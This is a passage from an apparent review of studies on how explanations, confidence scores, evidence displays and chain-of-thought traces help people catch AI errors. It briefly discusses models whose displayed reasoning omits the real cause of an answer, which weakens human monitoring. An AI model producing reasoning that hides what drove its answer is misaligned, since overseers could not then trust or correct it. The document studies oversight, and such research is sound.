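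The hotel reviews show how this standard can mislead someone choosing an aid. People gained 14 percentage points from the AI and still didn't meet the standard. An aid that raised the pair from 69% to 72% would be an improvement, but it would fail too. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so the definition doesn't capture improvements that fall short of the standard. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the pair with the person alone can be the right test.

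### What an ideal user could gain

Overseers can fall short because they made mistakes or because there was little to gain from the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by calculating how well an ideal user would have done with the same information.

Suppose a clerk and the software disagree on 100 claims, and one of them is right each time. Sixty claims have printed receipts and 40 have handwritten ones. The software is right on 54 of the printed receipts but only 8 of the handwritten ones. The clerk sides with the software on 40 printed and 10 handwritten receipts, picked at random within each kind.

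| Policy | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always side with the clerk | 38 |
| Always side with the software (baseline) | 62 |
| What the clerk actually does | 64 |
| Side with the software as often as the clerk does (50 times), but only on printed receipts | 78 |
| Side with the software on all printed receipts and no handwritten ones (benchmark) | 86 |

The baseline is the better of the two policies that need no judgement about individual claims. The benchmark is the score of someone who knew how reliable the software was on each kind of receipt. The difference between them is 24 claims, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources. The clerk has gained 2. Of the other 22, the clerk loses 8 by siding with the software too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 14 by siding with it on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss.

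The manager can use this to decide what kind of aid to look for. Telling the clerk to trust the software more could recover at most 8 claims, while a warning on handwritten receipts could recover more. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance. People did accept too much advice, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and far less than accepting advice on the wrong questions did.

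In an experiment on hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal user would have gained little from adding human judgement. Such an experiment can't show much about whether an aid helps people outperform the AI, because hardly any aid could help them do that.

Guo and colleagues point out that an ideal user would gain nothing from an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer, because that user has already drawn every conclusion from both. Such a user would also gain nothing from the strip if it only enlarges digits already on the screen, but the strip could still help a real clerk, who gets tired and skips things. Because a benchmark measures only how much useful information there is, an experiment is needed to find out whether an aid helps people use it.

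The benchmark can also be hard to estimate. Receipts can be grouped as printed or handwritten, but every essay or medical record is different. If researchers treat each case as unique, the ideal user effectively knows every answer in advance, which sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates people's losses. If they group similar cases, they may set it too low. Guo and colleagues used the higher estimate in their main analysis and confirmed their conclusions with the lower one.

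### Time and the location of the error

An aid can help an overseer catch more errors per claim but fewer per hour. In the opening example, 10% of claims were wrong, and the strip raised the hit rate from 60% to 80%. Suppose a claim takes 30 seconds to check without the strip and a minute with it. In an hour without the strip, a clerk checks 120 claims and catches about 7 of the roughly 12 errors in them. In an hour with it, the clerk checks 60 claims and catches about 5 of roughly 6 errors. If the department pays the unchecked claims anyway, more errors get through when the clerk uses the strip.

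Extra staff time can go unnoticed in the same way. Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI judge each case separately, and asked a second person to decide when they disagreed. Accuracy was an average of 4.45 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice, but the method needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Fok and Weld count speed as part of performance and argue that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. For example, checking a path that the AI has drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding one.

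Detection scores can also include lucky guesses. The unaided reviewer flagged 10% of the correct outputs, so some of their suspicions were baseless. If they had baseless suspicions about the wrong outputs at the same rate, about one of their ten hits was luck.

Researchers can check whether an overseer rejected an output for the right reason by asking what is wrong with it, as well as whether anything is. Chen and colleagues did this for rejections of bad recommendations, and in 98% of them the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. The check matters most when somebody has to repair the output. A clerk who flags a claim because the date looks odd, when the mistake is in the amount, is counted as catching the error, but may then correct the date and pay the wrong sum.

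## Explanations, confidence scores and cited evidence

One way to choose an oversight aid is to ask overseers what they want. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, did this with 12 people who had experience of marking students' work. In four groups of three, they spent 20 minutes checking the points an AI system had given to 82 answers. Later they sketched the screen they would have liked. Three groups asked for confidence scores, one for explanations, and one for figures on the AI's accuracy. Three groups also wanted the software to highlight the parts of an answer that had decided its mark.

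Most participants had started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said that if they had confidence scores, they would start with the answers where the AI's confidence was lowest. That is a sensible way to choose what to check, but a score may not help the overseer judge an answer. Faas and colleagues didn't test the designs, so we can't tell whether they would have helped the groups catch more marking errors.

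### Preferred explanations and correct decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people decide better with the kind of explanation they prefer. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each photograph and was wrong on six. One kind of explanation showed photographs of four meals that the AI had classed as similar to the one being judged. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Sixty-five people used each kind for half of the session and then chose between them.

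| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Share who trusted it more | 35% | 65% |
| Share who found it more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the list, but with it they accepted about half of the wrong recommendations, compared with 37% when they saw photographs of similar meals. The photographs also made them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 0.8), so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference. Overall accuracy was almost the same with both, because the AI was right three quarters of the time, but a manager who worried about missed errors would still have a reason to overrule people's preference for the list.

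People's ratings matched their performance better when the comparison was between having explanations and having none. Another 19 people saw the AI's recommendations without explanations. They rated the AI's helpfulness at 3.26 out of 5, compared with 3.78 among people who had explanations, and they were right 68% of the time, compared with 74%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results, but it covers only one pair of explanations and one task.

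Preferences also changed with the way people worked. In a companion experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. So did eight of the 11 people who did the original task in person while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both procedures made people study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. If the manager tests the strip by asking clerks to talk through each claim, the clerks may recommend an aid that doesn't suit the way they normally work.

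People judged the meals correctly only 46% of the time on their own, so they could gain a lot by copying the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give each a chance to correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and sometimes also words that supported the opposite answer.

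On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. No form of explanation reliably improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

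Bansal and colleagues suspected that better explanations would do more, so in one version a researcher picked out the phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these explanations as useful, compared with 38% for the equivalent machine-made ones. On the book reviews, 50% did, compared with 40%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned to compare the ratings and did not test the differences for significance. With about 100 people in each group, the difference on beer reviews is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference on book reviews is not. The hand-picked phrases did not reliably improve accuracy in either task.

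Those ratings could still be right, because Bansal and colleagues measured only accuracy and the explanations may have helped in another way. People rated whether the explanations had helped them solve the task. Of those who described using the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said they used them to read faster. A well-chosen phrase might save a reader time without making the final answer more accurate.

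The same experiment gives some support to the request for confidence scores. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made seven mistakes among the 25 with the lowest scores and only one among the other 25. Somebody who checked only the low-scoring half could have found seven of the eight mistakes with half the work. But everyone with AI help saw a score, so we can't tell how much the scores improved people's decisions. In a sample of 409 written accounts, only 90 people mentioned using the scores. About a quarter of them had set a cut-off, such as accepting any answer with a score above 85%, and people who do that will miss every mistake with a score above the cut-off.

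The model's raw scores for the reviews were badly calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues also had to correct them, using other reviews with known answers, before anyone saw the scores. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, the AI is right on about 80% of the answers it scores at 80%. To make the same correction, the accounts manager would need a batch of claims with known amounts.

### The effort of checking

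If explanations mainly save people effort, effort may also explain when people use them to catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accepting the AI's answer takes no effort.

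Suppose the software misreads one amount in ten, and each mistake that gets through later takes up five minutes of the clerk's time. Checking a claim then saves the clerk an average of 30 seconds, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. A faded receipt takes a minute to read, so the clerk approves it unchecked. If the strip cuts the time to ten seconds, the clerk starts checking and catches more errors. A clear receipt takes 15 seconds without the strip, so the clerk was already checking those, and the strip just saves five seconds. The clerk has reason to like the strip in both cases, but it reduces errors only on the faded receipts.

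Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test this idea in five studies with a total of 731 participants. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) were much harder to follow, and people who had them accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. Paying people 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance. These results fit the example of the receipts.

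In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That result has little practical value, because software that can mark where its own answer breaks the rules could withhold the answer instead. Ordinary AI mistakes are also seldom this easy to see.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation, which is a more demanding test of opinion than a rating. Participants chose five times between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. The value of the explanation to participants was the number of credits they were finally willing to give up.

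People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions (interval 10 to 28). These amounts are rough because, under the published formula for changing the offer, someone who always chose the explanation would appear to value it at about 67 credits, when the true value could be anywhere up to 100.

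People paid more for the highlighted path than for the other format, which matched their performance, since they accepted fewer wrong answers with the path. But they also paid more for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, although it hadn't clearly reduced over-reliance in either. They seem to have been paying for the effort it saved, whether or not it made them more accurate. If the clerks would give up part of their bonus to keep the strip, the manager can be fairly confident that it saves them work, but less confident that it helps them catch errors.

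Designers can also make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. One example is making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these designs reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

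Effort can explain why people's opinion of an aid was a good guide to its value in the mazes and a bad one here. The highlighted path helped people catch errors by making checking easier, so they had reason to want it, whereas a forced wait helps by making them do work they would rather avoid. Annoying aids don't always help, though. In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, making people answer first increased over-reliance.

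### Explanations that let people check the answer

A highlighted path through a maze is useful because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Fok and Weld argue more generally that when people make decisions with AI advice, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that a description of how the AI reached the answer seldom does this. They compare a good explanation to a finished colouring of a network, in which each point has one of three colours and no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long time, but anyone can check one quickly.

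Whether an explanation helps depends more on the question than on the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, and the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If someone asks whether a film review is favourable, the AI can highlight a sentence of praise, but the rest of the review may be hostile. The reader has to read the whole review to check, so the highlighting saves no work.

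An explanation can also answer only part of a question. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, a person can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether another path leads to that exit. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one exit wouldn't be enough. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. Some answers, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, can't be checked at all when the person has to decide.

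On this view, the strip is a good aid for reading an amount because the clerk can compare its digits with what the software typed. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to reflect how the AI worked, so by their argument the strip would be just as good if the software had never used that part of the image. The clerk can use a confidence score of 70% to judge how often to expect a mistake, but can't compare the score with the receipt.

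Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, people could verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone even though the explanation did not let people verify the answer. These three are less clear, because the pair also did better than either alone when there was no explanation.

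This neat pattern calls for some caution because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. At least one of the five successes, Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of trivia players, is doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies where the human-AI pair did not outperform the AI alone.

The table also lists some useful explanations as failures, because it counts a success only when a person working with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The food explanations, for example, raised people's accuracy to 74%, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The table is therefore better evidence about when people can outperform an AI than about when an explanation is worth having. The maze studies better support the narrower claim that people catch more errors when an explanation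 makes checking easier, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the ease of checking and kept the task the same.

### Checking facts with nine different aids

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly compared evidence that raters could check with the AI's own conclusions. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI assistant's judgements matched these labels 87.7% of the time. For raters recruited online, individual judgements matched 75.1% of the time and majority judgements 80.6%.

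Before showing anyone the assistant's work, Jain and colleagues used its confidence scores to divide up the sentences. They kept the assistant's verdict where its score was above 62% and used the raters' majority view for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, because the raters were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences and the assistant on only 60.5%. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because they chose a cut-off that worked well on these. Still, they successfully used the scores as the marker in the workshop had wanted, to decide where people should look.

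Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Ten groups, each of about 72 raters, worked on 611 sentences with low or middling scores. One group had no aid, and each of the other nine had a different one. Eight of the aids showed selections from the assistant's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The ninth, a "debate", showed two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.

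The main analysis covers the 280 hardest sentences. The table compares unaided raters with two of the assisted groups. In the bottom row, the figure for sentences where the AI was wrong is calculated from the other two. The last two columns use the formulas for discrimination (d′) and for leaning towards acceptance (*c*).

| Aid | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | d′ | *c* |
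|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Search results and quotations mostly helped raters tell when the AI was wrong. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict mostly made raters more willing to agree with it. They got more answers right on sentences where the AI was right, but made more mistakes where it was wrong, which offset most of the gain.

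Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. Yet every score on these 280 sentences was 62% or lower, which was a fair warning, since the AI was wrong on about 40% of them. The instructions had told raters that the assistant could be mistaken and that they could treat the score as its chance of being right. The same scores had worked well when the researchers used them to decide which sentences people should check.

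The advantage of showing search results and quotations is less certain than it looks. This was the only one of the nine aids that produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy (*p* = .023). Among nine comparisons, a *p*-value that low will turn up by chance fairly often, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a value below about .006. The harm from showing the reasoning and verdict is much better established (*p* < .001).

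Jain and colleagues then gave the search results and quotations to a larger group of 264 raters. When the researchers combined this group's majority views with the AI's confident verdicts, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no aid. But the unaided ratings came earlier, and many of the raters had practised since then.

Practice mattered a good deal. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without an aid were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones, they were right 74.1% of the time, and search results and quotations no longer reliably helped. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, clearly worse than those with no aid. Combining the unaided raters' majority views with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Much of the earlier rise to 91.3% may therefore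 have come from practice.

An aid that helps new clerks could in the same way hold back experienced ones, and the manager would have to repeat the test with planted mistakes after a few months. Jain and colleagues did not track individual raters' progress, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

Some results don't fit well with the idea that people rely on AI to save effort. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, raters without an aid did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the reasoning and verdict. Money had helped in the mazes. This difference may be because the maze players earned money for each right answer, while the fact-checkers had to reach a target. The reasoning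 may also have sincerely persuaded the fact-checkers, in which case paying them to try harder wouldn't help much.

The useful aid did not save time either. Raters took longer with each of the nine aids than with none, and search results and quotations were among the slower aids. If people rate an aid by the effort it saves, they might well have preferred to see a verdict.

Jain and colleagues asked raters with an aid to mark it after each sentence as not at all, somewhat or extremely helpful, and let them add comments. The paper reports no results from these ratings. The ratings could show whether raters rated the verdict that misled them as more helpful than the quotations. They could also show whether individual raters were right more often on the sentences where they had found the aid helpful, which is the question Ana and Ben's records raise about the strip.

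### Showing more than one answer

Showing people several possible answers is another way to discourage them from simply following a verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a wider range of problems. Rishub Jain, who had co-led the fact-checking study, also led this one. The new study used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, the reading of long documents, difficult academic subjects and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

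Sorting by confidence had worked for fact-checking but barely improved accuracy here. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and using people's answers where the AI was less confident raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain. The scores also did little to identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Before the manager sorts claims by confidence score, it would be worth checking that the scores are lower on the amounts that the software misreads.

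Xu and colleagues then took the questions where the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help did about as well as if they had copied its first choice.

The AI got more than 60% of the questions wrong, but about two thirds of the improvement in people's accuracy came from the questions it got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions. It rose by 5.3 points on the questions the AI got wrong, which could easily be chance. The improvement helps someone who wants more correct answers, but it is much less useful to an overseer, whose main job is to notice when the AI is wrong.

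Showing people alternatives may have more effect when the alternatives come with arguments on both sides and no recommendation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts on a mock social media site and chose the provision of German law they thought applied. Some had no AI help, some saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and some saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none recommended.

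When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when the AI was right. But seeing a single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people with no AI help. Each person with AI help saw only one mistaken output, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep weighing the arguments after hundreds of reports.

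In the fact-checking study, the debate format also avoided over-reliance, but raters who used it were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than raters with no aid. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, and that raters had to read twice as much text as with any other aid, which may have led many to ignore it. The two sides could be much shorter for a smudged digit on a receipt. The software could show both a 3 and an 8 next to the strip and leave the amount blank until the clerk chose one. The clerk would then have to look at the receipt every time, even when the software would have been right.

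## Displays of a model's chain of thought

The software could also show the clerk the chain of thought that the model wrote before it filled in the amount. Most leading models now write one, because it makes their answers more accurate. Users may see the raw trace, which is the whole text, including false starts and second thoughts, or a summary, often written by another model. They may instead see an explanation written afterwards to justify the answer, by a model that may not have been given the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries, while some open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, show the raw trace.

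None of these displays is a dependable record of what produced the answer. Suppose the model enters $80 for a smudged receipt because the employee's last three claims were for $80. Its chain of thought may mention only the shapes of the digits, so a clerk who checks that reasoning won't learn the real cause. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues that found this kind of mismatch between the stated reasoning and the real cause. A flawed trace can also come before a right answer, or a sensible trace before a wrong one. By Fok and Weld's argument about explanations, such text can still help the clerk check the amount.

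*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with one kind of display. Readers of raw R1 traces reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than readers of summaries, of explanations written afterwards, or of traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct. That effort alone could lead readers to rate raw traces poorly.

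### Five displays for hard exam problems

In their paper on false trust, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared all three kinds of display. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. R1 had answered four of the eight incorrectly. The problems were meant to be too difficult for the participants to solve, so that they would have to rely on what the screen showed them. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

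The first of five groups of 25 saw only R1's answer. The second also saw the raw trace, and the third saw the answer with a summary of up to 250 words. For the fourth group, another DeepSeek model was given the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the fifth, the same model gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. The table adds discrimination (d′) and the leaning towards acceptance (*c*), both calculated here from the published acceptance rates.

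| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because a display that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

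The paper's introduction also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in the results, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided explanations.

The study doesn't show that traces are informative either. With about 200 verdicts per group, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ between the trace and the answer alone runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Even that is too narrow, because it treats every verdict as independent, although each person gave eight and four of the problems were the same for everyone. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would have required at least 75 people per group. The study can't distinguish the effect of the trace from that of the two-sided explanation at all.

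It is also unclear how informative a two-sided explanation is. The paper prints one for a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly. The case against the answer lists possible slips with this kind of integral, such as forgetting to halve a result, without claiming that R1 made any of them. A list like that would fit almost any answer. It may remind people that the answer could be wrong, which would explain why the group that saw both sides was less inclined to accept answers than the group that saw only the case in favour.

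How much people already knew may matter more than the format of the display. When they said they knew the answer to a problem straight away, they judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no display and 63.6% with the trace. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged it correctly 46.7% of the time with no display, 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation. These subgroups are small, but overseers who can easily check an answer themselves might also do better without the trace.

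There is firmer evidence that displayed reasoning makes people more willing to agree with an AI. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire each of 40 imaginary candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The AI had each candidate's scores for education and experience. For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality score, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Their final decisions on those candidates matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

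The personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but only 16.2 among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 among those who saw long reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew and the AI didn't. A simpler explanation for part of the shortfall is that people who saw reasoning had less room to improve. For the first 20 candidates, the AI was the better judge, and these people did slightly better because they agreed with it more. The researchers call agreement "trust" but didn't ask anyone to rate the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people thought it had helped.

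### When people called a display helpful

After each verdict, Palod and colleagues asked people who had seen a display whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces.

That question is about understanding the model rather than judging its answer. Someone could follow every step of a trace without knowing whether the answer was right. Taken literally, the ratings were also in the wrong order, because the one-sided explanations came from a model that hadn't produced the answers and so were the least able to show how R1 had reached them. People couldn't have known this, and they probably reported how easily they could follow the text.

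The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how the ratings went with people's verdicts:

| Display | Called helpful after accepting the answer | Called helpful after rejecting it | Right verdicts where "helpful" | Right verdicts where "not helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 76% | 21% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 85% | 35% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 75% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
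| Two-sided explanation | 75% | 68% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

When people rated a raw trace helpful, it mostly meant that they had accepted the answer. They accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones in these cases, so they barely distinguished between them. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. A manager who used these ratings to find the claims that clerks had checked well would therefore pick the wrong ones.

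Ratings of two-sided explanations showed the opposite pattern. People called these explanations helpful almost as often after rejecting an answer as after accepting it, and their verdicts were correct more often when they found the explanations helpful. Perhaps an explanation that gives reasons for both verdicts can seem useful whichever one the reader chooses, while a trace seems like a failure when the reader has just rejected its answer.

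The gap of 11 percentage points for raw traces could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 24, and the gap for two-sided explanations is no more certain. The gaps are also hard to interpret because people gave their verdict before they were asked about the trace. Some may have accepted an answer because they could follow the trace, while others may have called the trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer. A researcher could separate these effects by asking half of the participants about the trace before they gave a verdict.

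A confusing trace is weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong. People called the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers and 38 of the 100 right ones.

### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

A designer who decides to show reasoning must also choose how to lay it out. Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people from university classes and showed them six formats, all produced by GPT-5:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
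- plain step-by-step reasoning
- self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and goes with the majority answer
- Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan and then carries it out
- Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order
- Buffer of Thoughts, which fills in a template from similar problems

Everyone worked through three problems and saw all six formats for each. On one problem they looked for mistakes, after the researchers had planted a single error in some versions and left the others correct. On another they rated how far they would rely on each version and how easy it was to understand. At the end they voted for the best format on nine questions. The table shows three of the votes. The other votes were for "no difference".

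| Format | Most helpful overall | Easiest for detecting errors | Easiest for locating errors | False alarms | Errors located, once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 6 | 5 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 16 | 10 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 9 | 13 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
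| Direct answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 2 | 2 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that what people prefer differs sharply from what helps them, but the preference they measured was weak. Plan-and-Solve won the overall vote with 26%, but by only two votes out of 50, which is effectively a tie. People who used it raised more false alarms than with plain reasoning and often misidentified the faulty step.

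Answers to the more specific questions matched people's performance much better. People chose plain step-by-step reasoning by a wide margin when asked which format made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, and it had the fewest false alarms and the best rate of locating errors. They chose Least-to-Most when asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. It came second at locating errors, with two people failing to locate one, compared with one person for plain reasoning. Across the six formats, the correlation with actual success at locating errors was .70 for votes on the locating question and .26 for votes for the most helpful format. Six formats are far too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the results don't support the idea that people can't tell which format helps them find mistakes.

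In the ratings of each version, plain reasoning also had the highest averages for reliance (4.04 out of 5) and ease of understanding (4.12). Plan-and-Solve averaged 3.88 and 3.62. The final votes depended more on memory, because people had to think back over 18 displays, which the survey now called formats A to F.

Least-to-Most also won the vote for helping people evaluate a solution critically. Lim and colleagues think this contradicts its false-alarm rate, which was the highest. But a format that makes people more critical could easily make them suspicious of correct steps too, so the voters may have described its effect on them accurately. The rates differ by only a few people, though, and the researchers counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of those people may have been puzzled rather than suspicious.

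The experiment is better evidence about locating errors than about detecting them. People noticed between 92% and 96% of the planted errors in every format, including the direct answer, probably because they saw the same problem six times and could notice when one solution differed from the others. An overseer normally sees only one version. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning and Plan-and-Solve is unlikely to be due to chance (about one chance in 250, before allowing for the many pairs of formats that could be compared). But the errors weren't the same in every format, and in the problems about facts, the researchers could plant errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts.

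*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) also found mixed results for structured reasoning. Its display breaks the reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and result, and users can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. Eighty people checked four solutions to mathematics word problems, two of them wrong, with either this display or ordinary reasoning. They rated the structured version as more useful (5.83 out of 7, compared with 5.43) but judged fewer solutions correctly with it (62%, compared with 68%).

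Neither difference is well established. Schröppel tested only whether the structured version got higher ratings, and a two-sided test would not have found a significant difference in usefulness. The difference in accuracy is compatible with anything from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5. The structured text was also three times as long as the ordinary reasoning, so a shorter version might do better.

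### Trust in flawed reasoning

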